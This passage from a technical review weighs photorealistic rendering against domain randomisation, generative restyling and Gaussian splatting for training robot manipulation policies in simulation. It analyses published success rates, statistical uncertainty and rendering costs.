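| Average of the five tasks | 15.2 | 30.2 | 37.8 | 30.1 |

Jin and colleagues describe the improvement beyond medium as marginal. That is fair for four tasks, which gained between three and eight points, but success at placing the cup rose from 23 to 41 per cent. With 520 trials in each condition, the standard error of that difference is under three points, so chance variation in the trials cannot explain it.

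The paper reports no repeated training runs for any setting, so a single unlucky run with medium rendering could have exaggerated the jump. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all five tasks improved at both steps. If a step made no difference, all five would improve by chance only one time in 32.

The step from low to medium is the more informative because it turns on ray tracing and changes none of the other listed settings. Average success doubled, even though medium images must have been grainy, with only four samples per pixel and no denoising. More accurate light and shadow seem to have mattered more to these policies than a clean picture.

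The step from medium to high, as noted earlier, changes three settings at once, so the gain could come from less grain, from the extra bounces of light, or from both. Dividing the results by test condition gives a small clue:

| Real-world test | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | Gain from medium to high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 19.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| New backgrounds | 14.2 | 30.8 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
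| Changed lighting | 16.5 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 11.8 |
| Different objects | 17.2 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 6.2 |
| Extra objects on the table | 11.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

High rendering helped most when the real lighting changed, which is consistent with the policy learning how indirect light behaves from the extra bounces. But the gain was nearly as large in the standard setup, which had only 20 to 40 trials per task. One more training set, rendered with 32 samples and denoising but a path depth of four, would separate the effect of the extra bounces from that of sampling and denoising.

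### Appearance against physics

Jin and colleagues also conclude that visual fidelity matters more than physical fidelity. Replacing high rendering with low lowered scores by 23 points on average, while replacing normal physics with absurd physics lowered them by eight. But going from high rendering to medium also lowered them by eight. The two kinds of realism have no common unit, so the ranking depends on how much the experimenter changes each one.

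The training method may also have hidden some of the effect of physics. An imitation-learning policy copies recorded arm movements, and an arm reaches for a bell in much the same way regardless of gravity. Under absurd physics, successes fell by three-quarters on the hammer task and by half on the bottle task, both of which require a firm grip on something that can slip or swing.

Wei and colleagues found that physics mattered more in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. They trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations from one simulator and 50 from another that stood in for the real world. Giving both simulators the same physics improved performance by 15.5 per cent, while shifts in the objects' colours affected performance least. The robot's next action should depend on how the block slides and turns, so a policy trained with the wrong physics learns the wrong actions.

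As described earlier, completely removing the visual gap hurt these policies when the physics still differed, but helped when the physics matched. Giving the policy a label for the simulator each example came from also recovered the lost performance. A laboratory that mixes real and simulated data can therefore improve its rendering without this loss, as long as it gives the policy a label for each example's source.

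### How much variation adds

In separate experiments, Jin and colleagues varied five features of the scene, individually and in combination. The camera position changed by up to 1 cm and the table height by up to 3 cm either way. Each feature stayed constant within an episode.

| What varied in training | Success in all real trials (%) | Success in the standard setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 12.5 |
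| Irrelevant objects | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Lighting | 12.9 | 23.0 |
| Textures | 15.4 | 24.0 |
| Camera position | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Table height | 26.6 | 42.0 |
| All five | 37.8 | 50.0 |

Table height and camera position helped most. Combining those two with textures gave 34.2 per cent, close to the result with all five.

The standard setup suggests why. The policy trained without variation succeeded in only 12.5 per cent of trials, even with a plain white background, familiar objects and no changes in lighting. Unfamiliar textures cannot explain most of those failures. A more likely cause is a small error in measuring the real workspace, which better ray tracing cannot correct. If the real table is a centimetre lower than the simulated one, a policy trained at only one height may close its gripper above the cup.

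Training with varied table heights helped more than training with the kind of change used in the test. Under changed lighting, policies trained with varied table heights succeeded in 31 per cent of trials, against 18 per cent for policies trained with varied lighting. On tables with extra objects, the policies trained with varied table heights succeeded in 16 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent for policies trained with extra objects.

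Varying the geometry made the robot more capable overall, but varying the textures did more to reduce its dependence on a familiar background. When the real background changed, policies trained with varied textures kept 74 per cent of their standard success rate, compared with 60 per cent for those trained with varied table heights and 41 per cent for those trained without any variation.

Making the changes at every frame instead of every episode also raised average real-world success. The rate rose from 20.8 to 26.7 per cent for camera position, from 15.4 to 21.0 for textures, and only from 12.9 to 13.7 for lighting. A renderer that reuses earlier frames would be unsuitable for this method, because it would blend each old texture into the new one.

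### Fidelity and variation in the same experiment

The paper does not state which preset the unrandomised runs used. It was probably high, because the paper labels high rendering "Default" and its results match those in the randomisation table when all five factors vary. If so, the experiments fill three of the four cells in a simple comparison:

| | No randomisation | Full randomisation |
|---|---|---|
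| Low rendering | Not tested | 15.2% |
| High rendering | 7.2% (probably) | 37.8% |

Full randomisation with plain rendering did twice as well as ray tracing without randomisation. But rendering quality still mattered with randomisation, as success was two and a half times as high with the best preset as with the worst.

The missing result matters because the benefit of better rendering may depend on randomisation. If policies trained with neither succeeded 3 per cent of the time, better rendering would add about four points without randomisation and 23 with it. A policy that closes its gripper at the wrong height will miss the cup however well it interprets the shadows. Better images may help once training on varied table heights has corrected that fault.

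Reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries tasks in simulation and learns from success and failure, also raises success rates without any change to the images. Jin and colleagues trained another version of the model by imitation on unrandomised scenes, and it succeeded in 5.6 per cent of real trials. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 33.4 per cent without randomisation and 42.8 per cent with it. A policy trained this way has probably learned to recover from small errors, including those caused by misreading an image. Better rendering could therefore help it less, but Jin and colleagues did not compare rendering presets for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

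### Which kind of variation helps

Varying the lighting during training helped far more than varying the camera in *VLK* (2026), which trained a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects using rendered images from its own viewpoint. The team tested walking in a simulated laboratory with changes in lighting and camera position. The success rate was 41 per cent without visual variation in training, 48 with varied cameras, 87 with varied lighting and 90 with both.

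This order is the reverse of Jin and colleagues' result, where camera position helped more than lighting. The results likely differ because *VLK* ran this comparison in simulation, where everything was exactly where the policy expected it, apart from the deliberate camera changes. Lighting was probably the largest remaining difference. On a real robot, every trial also includes errors in measuring the positions of the camera and the table.

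Studies disagree similarly about irrelevant objects. These helped least in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but in a second experiment by Alghonaim and Johns, adding them to the training images improved position estimates more than textures did. Their network had to find one simple shape among cups, books and candles, so other objects were its main source of confusion. It still failed when one of them had the same colour as the target. Using random photographs as backgrounds was little better than using plain colours.

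These results suggest varying whatever is most likely to differ between the simulator and the place where the robot will work. If the laboratory has measured the camera and table precisely but cannot control the daylight, lighting may be the best thing to vary. If someone is likely to bump the camera stand, the camera's position may matter more.

### Large-scale training with plain rendering

The strongest evidence for variety comes from *MolmoB0T* (2026), a project at the Allen Institute for AI that trained robot policies without any real robot data. The team generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in more than 94,000 indoor environments, varying the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions.

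The main policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 pick-and-place trials on a real robot arm. The comparison policy, π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 per cent. The two policies also differ in design, but a version of MolmoBot with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, reached 46.5 per cent and clearly beat π0 itself. Much of MolmoBot's advantage therefore comes from the simulated data. The robot did worse at opening real doors, succeeding in two of nine attempts, partly because of hardware faults.

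The project probably did not use ray tracing. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of scenes it used, which users of the MuJoCo physics engine can render with either a classic OpenGL renderer or Filament, a more realistic real-time renderer. *MolmoB0T* treats Filament as a departure from the training data, which suggests that the training images came from the classic renderer. The team also generated the data on A100 graphics cards, which have no dedicated ray-tracing hardware.

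Switching a simulator's renderer to Filament tests how finished robot policies respond to re-rendering. In tests of picking up varied objects, with 1,000 episodes each, MolmoBot's success rate fell from 66.8 to 64.0 per cent after the switch. Three related policies lost between two and five points, and a version of π0.5 trained further on the same simulated data lost 2.5. Without that training, π0.5 scored slightly higher with Filament, at 7.0 per cent against 6.4. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but all five models trained on the data did worse with Filament. They seem to perform slightly better with the renderer used for their training data.

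Two choices in training may have made the policies less sensitive to rendering. The team froze the part of the model that interprets images, already trained on a huge collection of pictures, so that it could not adapt to quirks of the simulator. They also randomly blurred the training images, changed their colours, reduced the number of shades and sometimes removed colour, so the policies could not rely much on subtle shading.

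More variety did not always help. With the total fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of environments had little effect. Adding more object classes helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved real performance. Each of these real-world results comes from only 30 trials, which is too few to reliably detect a modest effect.

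*SimScale* (2026) also relied on variation. It turned one human demonstration into thousands of simulated ones with random lighting, textures and colours. The resulting policies handled real objects that were not in the training data, while the performance of the comparison methods dropped sharply on such objects.

Some tasks need even less realism. *HyperDrone* (Eschmann and Loianno, 2026) describes a small-drone simulator with three levels of shading. The highest level includes textures, lamps and single reflections, but no shadows and no indirect light beyond a constant brightness. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, the simulator renders 2.4 million 64 by 64 pixel images of a furnished room per second at this level, and 7.6 million at the lowest.

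They trained a network on images 80 pixels wide, using the highest shading level and random changes in brightness and camera position. The network then turned a real drone to match a stored view that included a chair and a ladder. They give no success rate and did not compare the shading levels in flight. The demonstration shows that a policy can work without having seen a simulated shadow. However, this policy only had to judge how far a room had rotated in its view, so the result may not extend to tasks such as judging the last centimetre above a table.

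None of these projects trained the same policy with better rendering, so their success cannot show that rendering makes no difference. MolmoBot might have succeeded more often with ray-traced images, or less often if the extra rendering time had meant fewer demonstrations.

### Where the two approaches conflict

Supporters of fidelity can point out that variety did not make up for poor images in Jin and colleagues' experiment. All three presets had full randomisation, yet the best gave more than twice the success of the worst. Huang and colleagues add that randomised images are visually incoherent and still do not match the materials and lighting of real scenes. Yang and colleagues cite work by Khanna and colleagues in which about 200 carefully made scenes produced better policies than about 10,000 automatically generated ones, though that result concerns the quality of the scenes and not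 the renderer.

Supporters of randomisation can reply that every simulated scene contains errors that better ray tracing cannot correct, such as wrong materials or misplaced lamps. Variation covers errors nobody has measured, including those in geometry, and often takes little effort.

A simple model shows how the two can work against each other. Imagine a policy that estimates the height of a gripper from two cues: the shading under it, $s$, and its position in the image, $q$. If the errors in the two cues are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_q$ in the training images, the best estimate is a weighted average:

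$$\hat h = w\,s + (1-w)\,q, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

With fixed lighting in the simulator, shading might be accurate to 1 mm and image position to 3 mm, which gives shading a weight of 0.9. If randomising the lights raises the shading error to 9 mm, that weight falls to 0.1.

On the real robot, take each cue's random error to be what it was under fixed lighting. If the renderer computed the shading wrongly, the policy's height estimate from shading might also be 10 mm off in every real frame. The table gives the typical error of the combined estimate:

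| Training images | Renderer's shading is wrong (mm) | Renderer's shading is right (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lighting | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Randomised lighting | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Randomisation trains the policy to ignore shading, which protects it when the renderer is inaccurate. But shading is the best cue when the renderer is accurate, and ignoring it then triples the error. Better rendering therefore barely helps the randomised policy.

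### How they combine

The conflict is weaker if the developer varies what differs between real rooms, such as lamps, wall colours and camera positions, and leaves the behaviour of light alone. Under any lamp, an object's shadow meets the object where it touches the table. Ray tracing preserves that relationship in every image, even with random lamps, so the policy can learn it. If a renderer leaves out shadows, or a script randomly recolours the image without regard to the lamps, the policy has no such rule to learn.

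Rendering quality still mattered with full randomisation in Jin and colleagues' experiment. They varied the colour, type, intensity and position of the lamps. The two ray-traced presets recalculated the light each time, which may have mattered because a policy could learn from shadows without depending on one particular lamp. An experimenter could test this by comparing random lamps in a ray-traced scene with random brightness and colour changes applied to the finished images.

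### Better images or more of them

For a fixed rendering budget, the choice also depends on how quickly additional data stop helping. In their pushing task, Wei and colleagues found that the error in predicted actions fell with the number of simulated demonstrations $N$ roughly as

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-0.285}$$

In robosuite's example, ray tracing is about 20 times as fast as path tracing. If the same power law held elsewhere, 20 times as many demonstrations would multiply the error by $20^{-0.285} \approx 0.43$. Path tracing would have to cut the error by more than 57 per cent to be a better use of the same rendering time. The threshold is lower when extra data no longer help. In the same study, success rates levelled off as the simulated data grew, and only more data from the target environment raised the level at which they plateaued.

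The exponent comes from one task and one kind of policy, so it is only a rough guide. Applying it here also assumes that rendering takes nearly all of the time. Each additional episode requires new planning and physics simulation, while path tracing an existing recording does not.

For small datasets, there may be no need to choose between photorealistic and simplified rendering. Jin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, or about 81,000 steps in total. Rendering one camera's images for every step at robosuite's path-tracing speed of 2.8 frames per second would take about eight hours on a single graphics card. That is a small effort compared with the 1,560 real-robot trials they ran for each training setting.

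At MolmoBot's scale, path tracing would take more graphics-card time than many laboratories have. The MolmoBot dataset has 295 million frames and took about 6,500 graphics-card hours to generate. Path tracing one camera's view of every frame would take about 29,000 hours at the same speed. Path tracing only a quarter of them, the share that was enough in Alghonaim and Johns' test, would take about 7,300 hours, roughly doubling the time needed to generate the dataset.

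## Generated and captured appearance as an alternative to better ray tracing

Better ray tracing does not correct wrong materials or add missing scenery. Two other methods take a scene's appearance from real images. Generative restyling uses an image or video generator to change how simulated frames look, ideally without changing their content. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a real scene from photographs, and the simulated robot then acts inside it. Training on restyled images has raised success rates on real robots by 19 to 61 percentage points compared with training on raw simulator frames. But both methods change much more than the rendering, so these gains are weak evidence about the value of path tracing.

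### How a video generator restyles an episode

Huang and colleagues built RoboRender from a general text-to-video model and about 130,000 clips of real robots. For each clip, existing programs estimated the depth at every pixel, cut out the robot arm and wrote a description of the scene. The model learned to reproduce the real video from these inputs.

To restyle a simulated episode, the user supplies the simulator's depth maps, its image of the robot alone, and a description of the materials, lighting and room. A diffusion model then generates 81 frames for each camera. The last frame of one clip guides the start of the next. The simulator's recorded actions then serve as labels for the new video:

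$$\hat V \sim G_\theta\big(\cdot \mid c(s_0,\dots,s_T),\, y\big)$$

$G_\theta$ is the generator, $y$ is the description, and $c$ extracts the depth maps and robot images from the simulator states $s_0,\dots,s_T$. Since depth maps do not depend on lighting, RoboRender would turn path-traced and simplified versions of an episode into nearly the same video given the same random noise. Any dark line under the gripper, including its width, comes from patterns the generator learned from real footage rather than from a calculation of light.

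*GigaWorld-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar appearance-transfer tool that also uses surface normals and can restyle both real and simulated footage. The tool estimates depth and normals from the video with neural networks, so a dark or grainy rendering could cause errors in those estimates.

In *DemoFoundry*, Wang and colleagues instead gave the generator ordinary colour frames from the simulator. They trained it on pairs of real and simulated videos with the same motion, as *ComSim* (2026) also did. To make these pairs, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra rebuilt real robot episodes in a simulator, replayed the recorded actions and rendered them from the original camera positions. It kept a pair only if every visible object's outline overlapped the real one by at least 80 per cent. In a test of this process, about 40 per cent of episodes passed after up to three rounds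 of corrections. The training set had 1,884 pairs, or about 25 hours of video when the footage from all cameras is added together.

For a new task, the agent rebuilds the necessary objects from a photograph of the scene and writes a program to control the robot. After each successful simulated run, an image editor combines the simulated layout with the look of the photograph to make a first frame. The video generator continues from that frame, following the simulated motion.

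### Restyled demonstrations on real robots

*DemoFoundry* trained policies to place a can in a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder. Each success rate below comes from 90 real trials, 30 per task.

| Training demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 raw simulated | 12.2 | 27.8 |
| 50 restyled | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| 50 real | 48.9 | 62.2 |
| 50 real and 100 raw simulated | 47.8 | 63.3 |
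| 50 real and 100 restyled | 72.2 | 82.2 |

The first two rows use the same simulated trajectories, so only the images differ. Restyling raised success by more than 30 points for both policies. Adding 100 raw demonstrations to the real ones made almost no difference, while adding 100 restyled ones raised success by 20 points or more. With 90 trials, the standard error of the difference between the last two rows is about seven points, so chance variation in the trials cannot easily explain that difference. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

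The prompt for the video generator describes the raw frames as "a simplified simulation rendering" and mentions their plain background. Wang and colleagues name MuJoCo and DexSim as possible simulators but don't state the renderer settings. DexForce's *Simulation Manager*, which documents software built on DexSim, lists three rendering options: a hybrid of rasterization and ray tracing, full ray tracing, and a slower ray-traced mode for the highest quality. By default, the choice depends on the graphics card. The raw frames could have come from plain rasterization or full ray tracing.

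The plain background of the raw frames may matter more than the renderer, since only the restyled frames showed the room and table where the robot would work. An ablation shows that restyling quality also matters. π0.5 succeeded in 44 per cent of trials with videos from the original generator, and in 60 per cent after the generator had trained on the paired videos.

RoboRender achieved a large gain in success rate without using a photograph of the test scene. Huang and colleagues tested policies in an office whose background, object shapes and camera view differed from the simulation. Over eight tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 10 per cent of trials after training on raw frames, 20 per cent after training with random textures and lighting, and 71 per cent after training on restyled video.

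Some of that gain came from added objects. RoboRender can erase part of a depth map and fill the gap with an object named in the description, so its training videos for four pick-and-place tasks included clutter, which the two comparison sets lacked. On a clear table, success on these tasks was 48 per cent after training on raw frames, 70 on randomised ones and 80 on restyled ones. With clutter, the rates were 20, 33 and 68 per cent. The 10-point gap between restyling and randomisation on the clear table could be chance at this number of trials.

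The raw frames came from two simulators. For the three tasks with MuJoCo images (opening a fridge, opening a drawer and picking out a green marker), policies trained on raw or randomised frames never succeeded. For the five tasks with images from OmniGibson, which runs on Isaac Sim, average success was 16 per cent with raw frames and 32 per cent with randomised ones. Isaac Sim's rendering could be more useful for training, but the tasks also differed, and handles are hard to find in any rendering because they often have the same texture as the door or drawer.

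### Different generators and several looks per episode

Huang and colleagues restyled the same simulated trajectories with three generators to test whether better restyling produces better policies. The table shows the policies' success rates alongside each generator's scores on real test clips.

| Generator | Drawer (%) | Fridge (%) | FID | FVD | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-Fun-Control | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 267.8 | 20.30 |
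| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 30 | 0 | 42.8 | 164.5 | 13.26 |
| RoboRender | 90 | 70 | 25.7 | 93.9 | 22.28 |

RoboRender's lead is too large to be chance, but three drawer openings in ten are not enough to reliably separate Cosmos from Wan. FID and FVD rank the generators in the same order as the robot results, while PSNR ranks Wan above Cosmos. RoboRender received images of the robot and the other two received only a written description, so drawing the correct gripper may have helped the policy as much as better textures did.

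In another experiment, the team kept half the simulated trajectories and restyled each one several times with different descriptions. For pick-and-place, average success rose from 48 per cent with one video per trajectory to 58 per cent with two, and a third video did not help further. For the drawer and fridge, average success rose from 0 to 45 per cent with an average of 1.5 videos per trajectory, and to 65 per cent with two.

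Making two videos from each of half the trajectories gives the same number of videos as making one from every trajectory, which produced 80 per cent success on the opening tasks. Varied appearance therefore replaced much of the benefit of new robot motion. The jump from 0 to 65 per cent is surprisingly large and comes from few trials, so its exact size is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies on simulated depth alone, which removes the visual gap in colour and texture. However, depth cannot show which of three markers is green. The depth-only policies succeeded in 25 per cent of the pick-and-place trials, compared with 68 per cent for policies trained on restyled video.

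### Rebuilding a scene with Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour, and a computer adjusts all of them until images of the blobs match a set of photographs. To draw a new view, the renderer sorts the blobs from front to back and blends their colours at each pixel:

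$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

$c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If a blob with brightness 0.8 and opacity 0.6 lies in front of one with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.9, the pixel's brightness is $0.8\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.9\times0.4 \approx 0.55$.

The formula has no term for light sources. The colours already include the light that was in the room when someone took the photographs, so the shadows are as accurate as the photographs, but they do not change when the simulated robot moves. If a mug stood on the table during the scan, its shadow stays in place after the simulator moves the mug, and a new gripper casts no shadow unless another method adds one.

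Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning*, used splats for the background and ordinary 3D meshes for objects the robot can move. Their system, RoboSimGS, works as follows:

1. A person spends about ten minutes scanning the scene.
2. The software builds the splat background and a mesh for each object.
3. GPT-4o examines pictures of the objects and estimates their density, stiffness and moving parts, such as the axis of a hinge.
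4. The software lines up the scanned robot with the simulator's robot, then adjusts the virtual camera until its image matches the real camera's.
5. The simulator performs the task with varied object positions, camera positions, lighting and arm paths.

Averaged over eight real tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 73 per cent of trials with 50 real demonstrations, 64 per cent with 50 simulated ones and 80 per cent with both. Without the variation in cameras, lighting and arm paths, the 50 simulated demonstrations gave only 46 per cent. The team also changed the real test conditions:

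| Training demonstrations | New lighting (%) | New object size (%) | Clutter (%) | New camera position (%) | New tabletop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 0 | 6 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 50 simulated | 46 | 63 | 51 | 57 | 49 |
| 50 real and 50 simulated | 54 | 71 | 60 | 71 | 66 |

The lighting result probably comes more from varied lighting than from splatting. RoboSimGS varied the light by rescaling the splats' colours and adding noise, which changes brightness and contrast but does not move shadows. The real demonstrations had no such variation. Applying similar colour changes to the real training images would show how much of the 46 points came from splatting. The paper also does not compare its images with ray-traced images of the same scenes.

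Captured scenes also differ in appearance from what the robot's camera records. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) point out that a phone scan has the phone's colours, while the policy learned from the robot's camera. They photograph the scene with the robot's camera and fit a formula that converts the scan's colours to match.

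A scan can also miss surfaces that the robot will see. *R2S-EGO* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a humanoid's movements to find the missing views, then fills them with generated images guided by the scene's measured shape. A real humanoid using policies trained in the improved scenes sat down successfully in 33 of 40 trials, compared with 4 of 40 for GaussGym, an earlier splatting system. The method also updates the surfaces used for collisions, so the gain may not come from appearance alone.

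### Captured objects in an ordinary renderer

*Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with splats, but converts them to textured meshes and renders them in Isaac Lab. It needs only a phone scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. The software tracks the objects' motion, adapts it to new starting positions and calculates matching robot movements. It sets every pose directly and does not simulate forces.

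One graphics card produced 51 demonstrations a minute, compared with 1.7 for a person controlling the robot. Across five tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded in an average of 68 per cent of real trials after training on 1,000 rendered demonstrations and 65 per cent after training on 150 real ones. With 150 rendered demonstrations, it succeeded in only 39 per cent, so each rendered demonstration was much less useful than a real one.

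Yu and colleagues report that the two kinds of data were equivalent to within five points, but each task had only 15 trials per policy. Even pooling five tasks and two policies gives an interval of nearly nine points either side of the difference, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

Success on one task fell with more varied backgrounds and tabletops, from 73 to 35 per cent for one policy and from 53 to 33 per cent for another. Each result comes from fifteen trials, which is too few to tell how much of the drop is due to chance.

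Because Isaac Lab renders the final images, an experimenter could render the same captured objects with both path tracing and simplified ray tracing. The scanned textures would still contain the lighting from the original scan. The method also assumes that objects are not very shiny, so it is least suitable for steel and glass objects, where reflections matter most.

### Why these methods are poor controls

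Restyling a raw frame can change the wood grain, the lamps, the background, the camera's colours and the edge of a pan at once. If a policy then improves, any of these changes could be the cause. The GPT-image-1 frames in *ENACT* have the same problem. Asking the generator to remove only reflections does not solve it, because the generator redraws everything else too.

The new images also contain information from outside the simulator. DemoFoundry uses a photograph of the destination, RoboSimGS uses a scan of it, and RoboRender learned from 130,000 real robot clips. A policy trained on their output has indirectly learned from real images even if it never saw a real demonstration. RoboRender's 61-point gain over raw frames and the 23-point difference between Jin and colleagues' low and high presets don't show that restyling is nearly three times as effective as ray tracing, because the robots,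 tasks and amount of real-world information all differed.

A fairer experiment would train separate policies on simplified, path-traced and restyled versions of each simulated episode. The difference between the simplified and path-traced results would measure the renderer's effect, and the difference between the path-traced and restyled results would show what restyling adds beyond it. *DemoFoundry*, RoboRender and RoboSimGS all lack the path-traced version.

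### Checking that the motion survives

If a generator always draws a cup 1 cm to the left of its simulated position, but the recorded action still leads to the original position, the policy learns to reach 1 cm to the right of any cup it sees. It will make the same error on the robot. If the error instead varies randomly between videos, much of it averages out, although the policy may become less precise.

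Wang and colleagues compare each restyled video with its simulated original. In their test, 97 per cent of tracked points on the gripper and objects were within a 5 per cent tolerance, and 95 per cent of events, such as a grasp, happened within half a second of the right time. RoboRender scored 87 per cent for points and 55 per cent for events.

These checks are much looser than those for matched variants. If the 5 per cent refers to image width, a point in a 640-pixel-wide frame could be 32 pixels off, or about 6 cm at a distance of one metre from a camera with a 60-degree view. In half a second, a gripper moving at 30 cm per second travels 15 cm. The training pairs are also inexact, since a block 4 cm wide can be more than 4 mm out of place and still have 80 per cent overlap.

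Visible failures include a gripper that was absent from the real video and misshapen fruit in the wrist camera's view. Training on paired videos reduced both problems, but Wang and colleagues still report drift over long videos and inconsistencies between camera views. Ye and colleagues score GigaWorld-0's videos for consistent geometry and plausible physics, and reject the worst. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) checks restyled videos against the simulator's labels.

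When a model generates the motion too, the errors can be more serious. In an example from *EVO-WAM* (2026), the generated video shows a stapler reaching a scale, but replaying the same actions in a simulator leaves it on the table. *EVO-WAM* uses a network to check whether each video matches its actions. Among videos that appeared successful, replaying the actions succeeded for 86 per cent of those that passed the check and 47 per cent of those that failed. *RoboCurate* (2026) infers actions from a generated video, replays them in a simulator and compares the motion in the two videos.

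Replay is less informative for restyled episodes because their actions already worked in the simulator. The experimenter instead needs to compare object outlines in the restyled frames with the simulator's masks, especially just before contact.

### Cost, control and repeatability

Restyling can take as long as path tracing. Wang and colleagues estimate that restyling a 30-second demonstration from three cameras, or 2,160 frames, takes 15.3 minutes on an H100. Path tracing that many frames at robosuite's speed of 2.8 frames per second would take about 13 minutes on an RTX 4090. RoboRender originally needed 68.8 seconds on an H200 for 81 frames from each of three cameras. A version with fewer denoising steps takes 4.29 seconds, or about 57 frames per second, which is close to robosuite's speed for ordinary ray tracing.

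Splatting is much faster once the scan is ready. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 648 frames per second for one scene and about 10,000 in total across 2,048 scenes on one graphics card. The speeds below come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| | Path tracing | Generative restyling | Gaussian splatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | About 3 | About 2 to 57 | Hundreds to thousands |
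| Preparation | Model the objects, materials and lamps | Train or obtain a generator and describe the scene | Scan and rebuild each scene |
| Control | Can change samples, bounces or one lamp separately | Easy to request a new look, hard to change only one effect | Easy to move the camera, hard to change the light correctly |
| Repeatability | More samples bring every run closer to the same image | New random noise can change textures and shapes | The same reconstruction gives the same view, but a new scan may differ |
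| Best use | Diagnostic tests | Bulk training data with varied appearance | Bulk training data for a known place |

A diagnostic test needs path tracing because the experimenter must know exactly what changed. For bulk training data, restyling is better when the robot will encounter many rooms and objects, provided the motion checks are strict enough for the task. *DemoFoundry* estimates a cost of about $9 to program a task and $0.77 for each demonstration, against $2.42 for one collected by a person. By those estimates, generated data become cheaper at the sixth demonstration. Splatting is better when the robot will stay in one place that someone can scan.

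Restyling can also run while a policy is acting. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a generator that converts simulator output in four denoising steps, which is fast enough for the policy to respond to each new image. This makes restyling usable for reinforcement learning.
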